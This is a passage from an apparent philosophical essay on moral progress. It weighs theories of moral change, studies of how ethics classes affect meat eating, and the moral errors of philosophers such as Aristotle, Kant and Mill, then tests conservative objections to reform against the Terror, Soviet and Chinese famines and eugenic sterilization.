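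Richard Rorty argued in "Human Rights, Rationality, and Sentimentality" (1993) that the spread of human rights owed little to moral knowledge and a great deal to people being moved by sad stories. To make someone care about a stranger, he thought it worked better to describe what it is like to be far from home, or how the stranger's mother would grieve for her, than to argue, as a philosopher might, that they share a rational nature. He accepted that this approach leaves the weak waiting for the strong to become kinder, and that frightened people do not listen well.

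The subordination of women is the hardest case for Rorty. Many of the MPs who voted against women's suffrage in 1867 presumably loved their mothers, wives and daughters. The MPs had also read plenty of novels about unhappy women. They could sympathize with a woman without thinking she should vote, just as audiences wept for the slaves in *The Benevolent Planters* without wanting to free them.

### Ordinary reasoning

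Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar argued in 2012 that ordinary people reason about morality by comparing cases, and that this reasoning combines feeling and argument. Suppose a man is disgusted by someone who kicks a dog, but eats bacon from pigs kept in crowded sheds. A friend asks him what the difference is. He judges the kick wrong because it disgusts him, and his friend's question prompts him to apply the same judgment to the pigs. If he can't find a difference that matters, he has some reason to give up the bacon. The Germantown Quakers used this method when they compared buying a stolen man with stealing him.

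Campbell and Kumar's account implies that moral opinion should spread from accepted cases to similar ones. But a person who judges similar cases differently can also become consistent by giving up his original judgment, for example by deciding that kicking dogs is not so bad, or he can invent a difference between the cases. The American South fits their account poorly. Slaveholders and abolitionists both accepted the golden rule and argued about it for decades, but Anderson thinks these arguments settled nothing, because slaveholders thought race was a difference that mattered.

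Michele Moody-Adams argues that people usually have the moral concepts they need but avoid seeing what those concepts require. In her view, social movements carry out moral inquiry themselves rather than merely publicizing what philosophers have discovered. In 1975, for example, women at Cornell University began using the term "sexual harassment" for behaviour that many people had dismissed as flirting. Once the behaviour had a name, other women could see that they had suffered the same wrong, and lawyers could argue that it was discrimination.

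Moody-Adams's account fits the women's movement better than the decriminalization of homosexuality. Bentham and the French legislators of 1791 had no gay movement to learn from. Movements can also be wrong. Mary Ward and the women who signed her appeal against women's suffrage campaigned too, so Moody-Adams needs a way to distinguish a movement that has learned something from one that is merely well organized.

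### Security and crisis

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argue that moral progress depends on the conditions people live in. They think humans evolved to become wary of outsiders when faced with disease, scarcity or threats from other groups. People can extend their concern to strangers where they are safe and institutions work. Moral gains can therefore reverse when people feel threatened, even if a politician invented the threat. American support for legalizing gay sex did fall in the 1980s, when AIDS was spreading.

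Buchanan and Powell's theory has more trouble explaining rich societies that behave badly. Some of the wealthiest countries in eighteenth-century Europe ran the Atlantic slave trade, and today's rich countries confine more animals than any earlier society could have. They can answer that security makes inclusion possible without guaranteeing it. That is plausible, but then something else has to explain why a secure society includes one group and not another.

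The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi attributes moral change to practices that stop working. Her *Progress and Regression*, published in German in 2023 and in English in 2025, treats progress as a way of learning from crises. A marriage law that assumes wives will obey, for example, runs into trouble once wives can earn their own living. A society regresses when it blocks this kind of learning. Debate over the book in 2025 was largely about whether she can recognize learning without saying what a society should learn. If a government dealt with unrest by jailing the protesters, it would regard the problem as solved. Jaeggi can say that it has only suppressed the problem, but her critics suspect that she needs a moral standard to distinguish suppressing a problem from solving it.

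The British slave trade is an awkward case for her because it was still profitable when people turned against it. The loss of the American colonies was a crisis, but slavery had not caused it.

### Testing arguments on students

These theories rest mostly on history, so nobody can test what would have happened without the pamphlets or the rebellions. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) ran an experiment with 1,332 students on introductory philosophy courses in California. One group read an essay by James Rachels against eating meat from factory farms and discussed it for fifty minutes. The other group did the same with an essay on giving to charity. The researchers assigned students to groups almost at random in the spring but could not do so in the autumn, so the trial was not fully randomized.

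Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. Eric Schwitzgebel had predicted no detectable change in what students bought, because his earlier surveys had found that ethics professors ate meat about as often as other professors. A separate test with $10 restaurant vouchers found no effect. In each group, 10% chose a meal without meat, though only a third of the students used their vouchers.

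In the earlier study, all the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and many students had watched an optional film with footage of factory farms. For *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) therefore used assistants with various diets and showed the film to only half the classes. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, with no difference between those who saw the film and those who did not. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 51% to 42% among the 113 students whose receipts they could obtain, but did not change among 226 students outside the courses. The fall may have been bigger among students who saw the film, so Rorty could still be right that images do more than essays to change what people do.

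How long such effects last is less clear. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a study of 215 economics students in which Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante taught half the classes about meat's effects on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58% of those students' purchases to 54%, then returned to roughly its old level within the academic year. In a later trial, published in 2023, the same economists found a reduction that lasted three years. Immediate effects can be much larger. In *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption* (2025), 72.7% of participants who saw a video about the environment chose a vegetarian or vegan meal, compared with 29.4% of those who saw a different video.

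So argument in a classroom can change behaviour, at least for a while. But a student who chooses a meal without meat gives up very little. Anderson's claim is about people who stand to lose power or income, such as the owners of livestock farms, and nobody has run this experiment on them.

### Forecasting moral opinion

In a 2019 study of 74 issues, Pontus Strimling and colleagues found that positions people can defend by appealing to harm or fairness tend to gain support across a whole population. They explain this by assuming that such arguments can persuade almost anyone, while appeals to authority, loyalty or purity persuade only conservatives. Stockholm University summarizes the study in *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*.

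Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives are both evenly split on gay marriage, which people defend as fair and oppose as impure. Everyone hears one argument against their own position. The fairness argument persuades 10 of the 50 liberal opponents, but the purity argument persuades only 5 of the 50 liberal supporters, so liberal support rises to 55. Each argument persuades 10 conservatives, so their support stays at 50. Supporters are now a majority overall, so conservatives will hear more arguments for gay marriage than against it. Their support will begin to rise too, even though they find the two arguments equally persuasive.

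Researchers measure a position's "argument advantage" by asking people which kinds of argument can justify it and which can justify its opposite. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) used this measure to forecast changes in opinion, and published their forecasts before the results of the next big American survey came out. They got the direction of change right on 68% of 60 issues, compared with 60% for projecting past trends and about half for guessing. Their forecasts of the size of each change were only slightly better than forecasting no change. The typical error was about 5.4 percentage points, the same as for projected trends, compared with 5.7 for a forecast of no change.

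The researchers blame a switch from interviews to online questionnaires, and events such as the murder of George Floyd. After seeing the results, they excluded 14 issues connected to such events, and their predictions for the remaining issues had the right direction 76% of the time. The theory did better over longer periods. Using opinion data up to 2010, it would have predicted opinion in 2018 with a typical error of 4.5 points, against 6.7 for a forecast of no change. But this test used past data, and people rated the arguments after much of the change had happened. They may find it easier to think of fairness arguments for a side that is already winning, although people who disagreed about an issue gave similar ratings.

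*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. The correlation between an issue's argument advantage and the direction and speed of change in opinion was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match. Homosexuality had the largest advantage, and the odds that a respondent would call it justifiable nearly doubled every decade.

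The model failed most clearly on immigrants' rights. Giving immigrants the same rights as citizens had almost as large an advantage, yet the odds of support fell by about a fifth per decade. Buchanan and Powell can explain this better, since many people see immigrants as a threat. Slavery is also a problem for the model. People could always have argued that slavery was cruel and unfair, but for most of history opinion did not drift against it.

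### What is left for systematic theory

Systematic theory seems to have mattered most to people who write laws. A campaigner can attack one practice at a time, but legislators need general principles to help them write rules for cases they have not thought about. The French legislators and the Wolfenden committee both relied on such a principle, and each time only a few hundred people had to be persuaded of it.

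Theorists have also given other people reasons to use, though these seldom depended on an ethical theory. Rachels's essay assumes only that it is wrong to cause great suffering for the enjoyment of a taste, which a Kantian, a utilitarian or someone with no theory can accept. The meat experiments therefore show that a philosopher's argument can change behaviour, but not that an ethical theory can. There is even less evidence that theory starts movements, since most began with people who had suffered a wrong or whose religion condemned it.

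Strimling's findings also suggest why some theorists were ahead of their time even when nobody read them. If public opinion tends to move towards positions supported by arguments from harm and fairness, a philosopher who starts from harm, as Bentham did, will often hold those positions before most people do. That would make his views a good predictor of later opinion, but it wouldn't show that they were right. A theorist who weighs everyone's interests equally would also expect to be ahead of public opinion on immigrants' rights, but so far opinion has moved away from his view.

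## Did great philosophers' moral errors come from their theories or their times?

Aristotle defended slavery, Kant ranked the races, and John Stuart Mill thought Britain should rule India without Indians' consent. Admirers usually attribute these errors to the philosophers' times, while critics blame their theories.

Four questions help decide between these explanations. The first is whether the philosopher argued for the error from his theory. Bentham did when he defended torture, so the error counts against his theory. The second is whether the error follows only when someone adds a false factual belief. A doctor who bled patients to cure their fevers may have had good ethics and been wrong only about medicine. The third is whether contemporaries already rejected the error, because if they did, the times cannot fully explain it. The last is whether followers could drop the error and keep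 the theory, as Christine Korsgaard tries to do with Kant's view of animals.

The answers are not always decisive. A philosopher who wants a conclusion can often find a way to derive it from his principles, and a factual mistake is not always innocent. A slaveholder who believes that his slaves are happy is making a factual mistake, but one he has a strong motive to make.

### Aristotle's natural slaves

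In the *Politics*, Aristotle argues that some people can follow reasoning but cannot reason for themselves. He thinks the soul should rule the body for the good of both, and that people who can plan should likewise rule people who can only carry out plans. He concludes that those who cannot plan are slaves by nature and are better off with a master.

Aristotle knew that some Greeks believed only convention makes one man a slave and another free, and that slavery is unjust because it rests on force. He conceded part of this. Greek custom let the victors in a war enslave anyone they captured, and he agreed that a captive who could reason for himself was not a natural slave. His theory therefore condemned some of the slavery around him. But he thought non-Greeks were generally suited to slavery, and he offered no reliable way to recognize a natural slave, admitting that nature often gives slaves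 the bodies of free men.

Most of us accept that people who cannot reason should be guided by people who can, since we treat small children this way. This principle supports slavery only if many adults cannot reason either, and Aristotle had grounds to doubt that. He recommended promising slaves their freedom as a reward, and his will freed several of his own. If they really could not reason, they would have needed guidance however well they behaved, and freedom would not have made sense as a reward.

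Aristotle also thought that citizens needed leisure for politics and philosophy, so somebody else had to do the work. He remarked that if shuttles could weave by themselves, masters would need no slaves. Bernard Williams argued in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that most Greeks thought slavery was necessary but did not claim that it was just. If Williams is right, Aristotle offered a justification for slavery that most Greeks had not.

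Aristotle's view of women also relied on the mistaken belief that females had less vital heat than males and were therefore less fully formed. Plato had already argued that women could rule. Modern Aristotelians such as Martha Nussbaum reject what Aristotle said about women and slaves but keep much of his account of a good human life.

### Locke and Hume

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke argued that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because nobody has the right to dispose of his own life. He held that only an aggressor captured in a just war may be enslaved. Such a man has forfeited his life, so his captor may delay killing him and use his labour instead. The captor gains no such power over the man's wife and children.

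Hardly anyone enslaved on an American plantation met these conditions. Even if a planter sincerely believed that every man sold on the African coast had fought in an unjust war, Locke's rule would still have required him to free the women who had never fought and every child born on his land. Yet Locke had helped to draft the Carolina constitution of 1669, which gave freemen "absolute power and authority" over their slaves, and he had invested in the Royal African Company, which traded in slaves. Historians disagree about how far he approved of what he drafted for his employers. But he never acknowledged that colonial slavery plainly failed his own test.

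Hume's error involved no moral theory. In 1753 he added a footnote to his essay "Of National Characters", saying he suspected that whites were naturally superior to all other races, because no other race had produced a civilized nation or an eminent individual. He had heard of a learned black man in Jamaica but supposed that people admired him as they would a parrot that speaks a few words. In 1770 James Beattie replied that nobody could know this without meeting every black person who had ever lived, and that the peoples of Mexico and Peru had built empires. Hume later confined the claim to black people.

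The footnote also contradicted the rest of the essay, in which Hume explained the differences between nations mainly by their governments and circumstances. Elsewhere he had condemned ancient slavery as cruel and degrading. But defenders of slavery quoted the footnote. Kant also cited it, in 1764, and concluded that black and white people differed as much in their minds as in their colour (Kleingeld 2007, *Kant's Second Thoughts on Race*).

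### Kant on race

Kant wrote in 1785 that we must never treat humanity merely as a means. Three years later, he published an essay that ranked Native Americans below black people and black people below the other races. He approvingly cited a pro-slavery writer who claimed that freed slaves never did proper work. In lectures from the same decade, he told his students which Africans made the most desirable slaves.

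Kant based this ranking on a theory of heredity. He thought the first humans carried the seeds of every race, and that each climate brought out the traits people needed there. He also thought this change was permanent, so people who later moved to a colder country would never adapt. He believed Nature had arranged this to discourage migration, and cited the supposed idleness of black people in the north as evidence.

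Georg Forster, who had sailed round the world with Captain Cook, objected that Kant was making the facts fit his theory. He also asked why a wise Nature would not let later migrants adapt as the first ones had. Kant's former student Johann Gottfried Herder had already offered evidence of the strength and culture of Native Americans. Kant reviewed Herder's book and wrote a long reply to Forster, so he must have known about the alternatives. Kleingeld finds that Kant ignored Forster's empirical objections in that reply and argued in a circle.

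The philosopher Charles Mills thought Kant was too clever to have missed such an obvious conflict between his ethics and his view of race. *Kant and Slavery* (Lu-Adler, 2022) quotes Mills's explanation that Kant meant his principles to apply fully only to "full persons", and did not count black people or Native Americans among them. If Mills is right, Kant was consistent, and the error is part of his moral theory.

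Kleingeld answered that Kant called every human being an end in itself and insisted that all the races were human. Charles Mills replied that she had confused two senses of "human", one biological and one moral. McNulty defends Mills in *Race, Culture, and the Horizons of Agency* (2025). Kant said that Native Americans had no culture and that black people had only the culture of servants. McNulty argues that by "culture" Kant meant a developed ability to set and achieve one's own ends. Since Kant also thought this ability gives people their moral worth, McNulty concludes that Kant denied moral worth to both groups.

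I doubt this, because Kant's own examples count against it. The freed slaves in his 1788 essay give up the trades they were forced to learn and become hawkers and innkeepers or go fishing. McNulty describes these pursuits as random and frivolous. But he also quotes Kant as saying that the capacity to set oneself "any end whatsoever" distinguishes humanity, and a man who would rather fish than cut cane has set himself an end. It is not so surprising that Kant missed the contradiction, since Locke was clever too and missed one that was at least as plain.

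Huaping Lu-Adler also thinks Kant was consistent, but for another reason. In her book *Kant, Race, and Racism* (2023), she argues that his moral theory is about human beings purely as rational beings, whereas his claims about race are about people with bodies who live in particular places, so the theory and the claims cannot contradict each other. Kleingeld (2024), in *Anti-Racism and Kant Scholarship*, replies that Kant thought morality takes the form of commands only because people have desires that tempt them to do wrong. A purely rational being would not need commands. This seems right to me. If Kant's principle did not apply to people with bodies, it could not forbid a man to borrow money he knows he can't repay.

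### Did Kant change his mind?

Kleingeld thinks Kant was inconsistent in the 1780s but corrected himself about ten years later. In 1792 he was still telling students that black people were "created for" labour on the Caribbean sugar islands. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he called the slavery there "most gruesome" and accused European states of treating the inhabitants of America and Africa as nothing. He also introduced cosmopolitan right, which forbids states to settle on land that other people use unless those people agree by treaty.

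Lu-Adler is not persuaded. Kant never withdrew his ranking of the races, and a 1799 reprint of his 1788 essay left it unchanged. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he mentioned black slaves on the Guinea coast as an example of goods for sale, without objecting. Lu-Adler thinks he criticized the slave trade mainly because it made wars between European states more likely. Kleingeld replies with Kant's draft for *Toward Perpetual Peace*, where he calls the trade a violation in itself and accuses Europe of using its navies to "bury masses of people on the bottom of the sea". Kant would have had little reason to write this if he were worried only about peace in Europe.

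Kleingeld has the better case about colonialism and the slave trade. It is harder to tell whether Kant came to believe in racial equality, since many abolitionists thought Africans were inferior and still wanted them free. *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism* argues that the racial hierarchy had been crucial to Kant's earlier defence of colonial rule. Kant had said that other races could not govern themselves, but he later looked forward to a lawful community of all peoples. That makes it likely that he had abandoned the hierarchy, though he never said so explicitly.

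Scholars also disagree because they draw on different texts. In *The Problem of Methodological Dogmatism*, Vereb and Parkhurst (2026) point out that readers can easily ignore Kant's racism if they stick to the three *Critiques*, but not if they include his essays and lectures. Vereb and Parkhurst also report that about a quarter of Kant's invested wealth was in a Königsberg sugar refinery, which probably processed slave-grown sugar. His investments are weak evidence of what his principles imply, but they are relevant to whether having those principles improved his conduct.

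Kleingeld thinks Kant's prejudice affected which problems he considered worth discussing, even if his basic principle was neutral about race. In the 1780s he wrote about a future world order without criticizing colonial conquest. His followers therefore have to add to his theory as well as delete the offensive remarks. Charles Mills eventually attempted this in a project he called Black Radical Kantianism. *Charles Mills' 'Black Radical Kantianism' as a Plot Twist for Kant Studies* (Huseyinzadegan, 2022) describes the project as "no mere upgrade" of Kant.

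### Kant on women and sex

Kant never revised his views on women. Kleingeld (2019), in *On Dealing with Kant's Sexism and Racism*, describes how he held that every human being has an innate right to freedom and equality, yet gave husbands command over their wives because he thought men were naturally superior. He denied the vote to male servants and to all women, but said that only the men must be able to work their way up to it. He argued that when two people unite, one must be subordinate, although the citizens of his ideal republic unite as equals. When he came across women scientists, he treated them as aberrations and kept his generalization.

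None of this follows from Kant's moral principle. He added a belief about women's nature and protected it from contrary evidence. According to UKrant's *Kant was a sexist*, his friend Hippel published a book calling for women's emancipation, so a better view was available to Kant from someone he knew.

Kant's views on sex are more closely connected with his theory. He thought that a person who desires someone sexually wants to use that person's body, and that anyone who agrees to this makes a thing of herself. Marriage solves the problem, in his view, because each spouse belongs entirely to the other, so each gets back the self they gave away. He therefore condemned all sex outside marriage. But his principle forbids using people *merely* as means, and unmarried lovers who care about each other's wishes are not doing that.

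Kant condemned sex between men as contrary to nature's purpose, which he took to be reproduction. Yet he said that a married couple need not intend to have children, since otherwise their marriage would end when they could no longer have them. By that reasoning, two men could give themselves to each other as a married couple does. Some Kantians, such as Helga Varden, now defend same-sex marriage.

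Kant's legal theory led him to a worse conclusion. While discussing whether to execute unmarried mothers who killed their babies, he wrote that a child born outside marriage had slipped into the state like contraband, so the state could ignore its destruction. He could reach this conclusion without a false belief about babies, because he thought that the law protects those who come under it and that the child was born outside it.

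### Utilitarians on empire

Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people improve through free discussion, and inferred that his principle of liberty did not apply to societies not yet ready for it. He wrote that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided the aim was to improve them and it worked. Scarre notes in *Utilitarianism and Evil* that Mill served the East India Company for thirty-five years and never visited India. Mill also claimed in 1859 that Britain intervened abroad for unselfish reasons and hardly ever for profit.

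Mill did not think Indians or Africans were inferior by nature. When Thomas Carlyle wrote that black people were born to serve whites, Mill called the doctrine "damnable" and argued that history and circumstances explained why societies had developed at different rates. In 1865 Governor Eyre of Jamaica answered a riot by having nearly five hundred black people executed, and Mill chaired the committee that tried to have him prosecuted for murder. He expected Indians to govern themselves eventually, once the East India Company had taught them how.

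Scarre thinks Mill valued self-government too little and overlooked how power corrupts rulers. He adds that treating people as incompetent keeps them from becoming competent. Mill knew this, because he said much the same about husbands and wives. In *The Subjection of Women* he told his readers to distrust an opinion if the judge had been tampered with. Until 1858, Mill was himself one of the officials who judged Indians unfit to rule themselves and whose salaries depended on that judgment.

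Bentham had used the same theory against colonies. According to Cain's *Bentham and the Development of the British Critique of Colonialism*, Bentham thought colonial trade merely diverted capital from uses at home, while the cost of defending colonies fell largely on the poor and the profits went to a small elite. In 1793 he wrote *Emancipate Your Colonies!* to persuade the French revolutionaries to give theirs up. Most of his argument was about the cost of empire to the ruling country. In a postscript of 1829 he said that he still held these views as a citizen of Great Britain, but held the opposite ones as a citizen of an empire that included India.

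The greatest-happiness principle could justify or condemn foreign rule, depending on what one believed about its effects. Suppose good foreign rule would improve a peasant's life by 3 units a year, and bad foreign rule would worsen it by 5. If the chance of good rule is 80%, he can expect to gain 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4 units a year. If it is 50%, he can expect to lose 1 unit. The principle does not determine that chance, and the people who estimated it usually worked for the empire.

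In *The Elements of Politics* (1891), Henry Sidgwick counted among the benefits of a justified conquest the pride that cultivated people feel when their nation spreads civilization. A utilitarian can hardly ignore this pleasure, just as Bentham could not simply ignore people's disgust at homosexuality, but it is odd to let the conquerors' satisfaction count in favour of conquest. Sidgwick did want colonists to treat fairly the people they displaced, but his biographer Bart Schultz criticizes him for doing little to challenge the racial assumptions of the imperialists he knew.

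### The excuse of the era

Some philosophers have argued that ancient slaveholders could not have seen that slavery was wrong, because nothing in their culture would have shown them. Michele Moody-Adams replied in 1994 that culture seldom makes people unable to question a practice, and that more often they choose not to find out what they could and should know. She calls this affected ignorance, and an example is a plantation owner who tells his overseer to spare him the details.

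Blaming the times is an even weaker excuse for philosophers, because Aristotle wrote down his critics' argument and Kant answered his critics in print. UKrant reports that Kleingeld thinks it too easy to call Kant a product of his time, because Kant was so good at debating other people's opinions.

Bernard Williams thought moral appraisal loses much of its point when a society is so remote that we could not seriously live as its members did. Miranda Fricker later applied a similar idea to blame, arguing that we should not blame someone for missing a moral truth if seeing it in his time would have taken exceptional insight. This might excuse an Athenian shoemaker who never thought about slavery, but it is harder to excuse Aristotle, who thought about it carefully and had heard the objection to it.

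The track-record argument is about whether philosophers were wrong, and Aristotle may have been wrong without deserving any blame. Excusing him as a product of his time even counts against the claim that systematic theory helps people rise above the prejudices of their time, because a philosopher who shared those prejudices is an example of theory failing to help.

### Which errors belong to the theories

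Bentham's defence of torture and Kant's denial of duties to animals came from their theories, since each follows from a central principle and doesn't depend on a factual mistake. Kant's remark about children born outside marriage also came from his theory, but from a part of his legal theory that his followers can easily abandon. Hume's footnote was a factual error. Aristotle's views on slavery, Kant's on race and Mill's on India each combined a principle with a false belief about what other people were capable of. Colonial slavery was wrong by Locke's own theory, but he took part in it anyway, and Kant made an exception for women that his principles didn't justify.

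I would still partly blame the theories when the mistake was factual, because each makes certain mistakes especially dangerous. A utilitarian has to estimate consequences, so he can do great harm if he overestimates the good his government does. Aristotle and Kant made a person's standing depend on reason, so underestimating someone's capacity for reason could lead them to give that person a lower standing. Most of these false beliefs also suited the people who held them, and Mill never applied his own test for such opinions to the East India Company.

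## Does reform by abstract principle lead to catastrophe?

A government that acts on a mistaken theory can do far more harm than the philosopher who thought of it. Since the French Revolution, conservatives have argued that rebuilding a society from general principles is dangerous, even when the principles sound good.

### Four conservative arguments

Edmund Burke, an Irish-born member of the British Parliament, attacked the Revolution in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought each person's "private stock of reason" was small, and that people did better to draw on the "general bank and capital of nations, and of ages." For example, judges adjusted English common law over centuries to cases that no single lawyer could have foreseen, so it contains more experience than any one of them had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, Burke also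 held that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself. But he wanted reformers to repair only the part that had failed.

The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott thought written principles in politics and morality were like a cookbook, which is useful only to someone who already knows roughly how to cook. He criticized the modern faith in the "sovereignty of technique", which VoegelinView's *Disposition, Not Ideology* explains as the idea that the right method can solve any problem. On Oakeshott's view, the greatest-happiness principle is at best a summary of what decent people already know how to do, and someone who had learned only the principle would apply it badly.

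The economist Friedrich Hayek thought many rules work for reasons nobody knows. In his account, groups adopt practices by accident, and the practices that help a group prosper survive through "a process of winnowing and sifting" (quoted by the historian of economics Bruce Caldwell). The preparation of bitter cassava, which contains cyanide, is a good example, though not Hayek's own. In parts of the Amazon, women scrape, wash and soak it for days before they cook it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, so a sensible newcomer might skip the other steps. The remaining poison would take years to make her family ill, and she might never connect the illness with her cooking.

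James Scott, a political scientist, argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that planners destroy local knowledge when they simplify a society to make it easier to govern. German foresters, for example, replaced mixed woods with rows of spruce that officials could count. The first crop grew well, but later ones often did badly because the foresters had damaged the soil. Scott blamed the worst disasters on four things, all of which he says are necessary for a full disaster (in a passage quoted by the writer Nat Eliason): a state's simplified picture of society, excessive faith in scientific design, an authoritarian government, and a population too weak to resist. DeLong (1999), in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, reads the book as continuing the Hayek school's long campaign against central planning.

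Social life is so complicated that any reform will have unforeseen effects. The philosopher C. D. Broad argued in 1913 that conservatives need a reason to think these effects will usually be bad, and he saw none. Hayek has a further difficulty, because practices that help a group prosper may hurt many of its members. Slavery, for example, enriched the groups that practised it but harmed the people they enslaved. Hayek did not claim that whatever survives is good. *Hayek's Legacy and the Future of Liberal Thought* quotes him as saying that we should aim to improve our institutions, so he needs a standard for judging them. Only people who were not slaves agreed on the error about slavery, which is a problem for Oakeshott's claim that "agreed error is superior to controversial truth".

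### The Terror

Burke made one of the best political predictions on record. In 1790, when many British observers still admired the French Revolution, he wrote that its philosophy led to "nothing but the gallows". He reasoned that once people stop obeying a government out of habit, it has to use force. Three years later the Terror began. French courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death in 1793 and 1794, thousands more died in prison or were killed without a trial, and civil war in the west killed perhaps 200,000.

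It is harder to say that abstract principles caused the Terror. The Declaration of the Rights of Man, which Burke disliked for its abstraction, forbade arbitrary arrest and presumed the accused innocent. Robespierre, the most powerful man in France during the worst months, had argued in 1791 for abolishing the death penalty. By 1793 France was at war with most of its neighbours, and about 70% of the death sentences came from the west and southeast, where there were armed revolts. In June 1794 a new law took away defendants' lawyers and most of their witnesses. The Paris tribunal then sent more people to the guillotine in seven weeks than it had in the previous fifteen months.

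War and unchecked power therefore explain much of the killing, though principle helped to cause the war in the west. The revolutionaries had reorganized the Catholic Church on what they considered rational lines and required priests to swear loyalty to the new arrangement, which outraged many villagers. But in February 1794 the assembly that ran the Terror also abolished slavery in the French colonies, appealing to the rights of man. A general objection to abstract principle therefore counts against abolition too.

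### Collectivization and the Great Leap Forward

In late 1929 Stalin's government began forcing some 25 million peasant households into collective farms. Officials believed large farms would be more productive, as large factories were. Many peasants slaughtered their animals rather than hand them over, and the Soviet Union lost about half its horses and cattle within five years. The state kept taking grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. Between five and nine million people died in the famine of 1932–33, mostly in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and southern Russia.

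Scott's argument about local knowledge fits Soviet farming well. In later decades peasants grew about a quarter of the country's farm output on private plots that covered about 3% of the land. But ignorance does not explain the famine deaths, because Stalin received reports of starvation and in January 1933 ordered the police to stop peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food. A mistake about farm size would have caused poor harvests, but it took an unaccountable government to keep seizing grain from starving people.

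The principle behind the policy also made such deaths easier to justify. In 1920 Leon Trotsky mocked "Kantian-priestly and vegetarian-Quaker prattle" about the sacredness of human life, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He thought revolutionaries had to use violence now to build a society that would respect the individual later. Utilitarians are more vulnerable to this reasoning than Quakers are. A planner who sees a 10% chance of improving a billion future lives by one unit each can expect a gain of 100 million units, and she can raise that figure indefinitely by imagining a longer future. A careful utilitarian would distrust that calculation, especially if she had made it to defend her own plan.

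False beliefs played a larger part in China. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government merged farms into communes of several thousand households and ordered peasants to plant seedlings much closer together, on the theory that plants of the same kind do not compete. Local officials were afraid to report failure, so they claimed record crops. The government announced a harvest of 375 million tons of grain, nearly twice the true figure, and used the false figure to decide how much grain to demand. Suppose a village grows 100 tons, needs 70 to feed itself, and owes the state a quarter of its crop. It hands over 25 tons and has 75 left, which is enough. If its officials report 190 tons, the state takes 47.5, and the village is left with 52.5, a quarter less than it needs.

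In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the policy. Mao dismissed him and purged people who agreed with him, and the famine lasted two more years. Most estimates of the death toll are between 15 and 45 million. India also adopted ambitious central plans in the 1950s, partly on the Soviet model, and these probably kept Indians poorer than necessary. But India had no famine on anything like this scale. The economist Amartya Sen argues that this was because newspapers reported hunger and the government had to face elections.

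### British home colonies

In the nineteenth century, several British reformers hoped to make the poor happy by moving them to planned farming settlements. Barbara Arneil describes three such schemes in a chapter of Varouxakis and Philp's *Happiness and Utility* (2019). The socialist Robert Owen drew up a layout with four farms, the Quaker William Allen specified the rooms in each cottage and the crops for each year, and William Booth, who founded the Salvation Army, wanted to train women in housekeeping for a month before they married. All three insisted that the settlers use spades instead of ploughs, partly because digging was harder work. Bentham, who had invested in Owen's mills, said that Owen's ideas "begin in vapour and end in smoke," although Owen's scheme was the only one of the three that was utilitarian in spirit.

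Arneil judges that all the colonies failed. She blames the founders for trying to change poor people's characters when the industrial economy was causing their poverty, and for never asking the poor what they wanted. Scott found the same faults in Soviet planners. But the colonies' founders had to raise money from donors and could not conscript a whole class of people, so their failures mostly wasted money and hope. Arneil also warns that supervisors in isolated colonies could abuse the people in their charge because nobody outside was watching.

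### Eugenic sterilization

In 1907 Indiana passed the first law that let doctors sterilize people in state institutions without their consent, to prevent them from passing on supposed defects. About thirty American states eventually passed such laws, and surgeons sterilized more than 60,000 people. In *Illiberal Reformers* (2016), the economist Thomas Leonard writes that many of the American academics who campaigned for better working conditions also supported eugenics. They thought that experts should manage society for the common good, and that experts understood heredity.

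In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize Carrie Buck, whose foster parents had put her in an institution after she became pregnant. She later said that one of their relatives had raped her. The state claimed that she, her mother and her baby were all feeble-minded. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a nation that can ask its best citizens to die in war can ask smaller sacrifices of others, and that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered sterilization. He was comparing cases, as the Germantown Quakers had done when they attacked slavery, rather than arguing from an ethical theory. Holmes was sceptical of general principles, and one scholar cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes him as a "pragmatic conservative".

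The factual beliefs behind the policy were badly wrong. Carrie Buck's daughter later made her school's honour roll. Even if a single recessive gene had caused feeble-mindedness, sterilization would have worked very slowly, because most carriers of such a gene are healthy. If 1% of people have the condition, about 10% of the copies of the gene are the harmful version. If no affected person ever has children, the share of people affected after *n* generations is

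(0.1 / (1 + 0.1*n*))².

After four generations, or about a century, the figure is still 0.5%, and it takes about 22 generations to reach 0.1%. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a similar calculation in 1917, ten years before the Court's decision.

Elected legislatures passed these laws and courts reviewed them, so dictatorship cannot have been the cause, contrary to what Scott's theory would suggest. But the patients had no power over the people who ran the institutions. Buck's lawyer was a friend of the institution's managers and barely defended her.

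Eugenics was also close to common sense among educated Americans. In a 1937 survey for *Fortune* magazine, about two-thirds of respondents favoured sterilizing "mental defectives". So the episode counts against ordinary opinion as well as against reformers who thought they were being scientific. The only justice who dissented in Buck's case was Pierce Butler, a Catholic, and Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilization laws in 1930. Conservatives can claim this opposition as a success for tradition, but so can Kantians for their own view, because the Catholic objection rested on the absolute principle that the state may not mutilate people who have committed no crime.

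### Old catastrophes and false alarms

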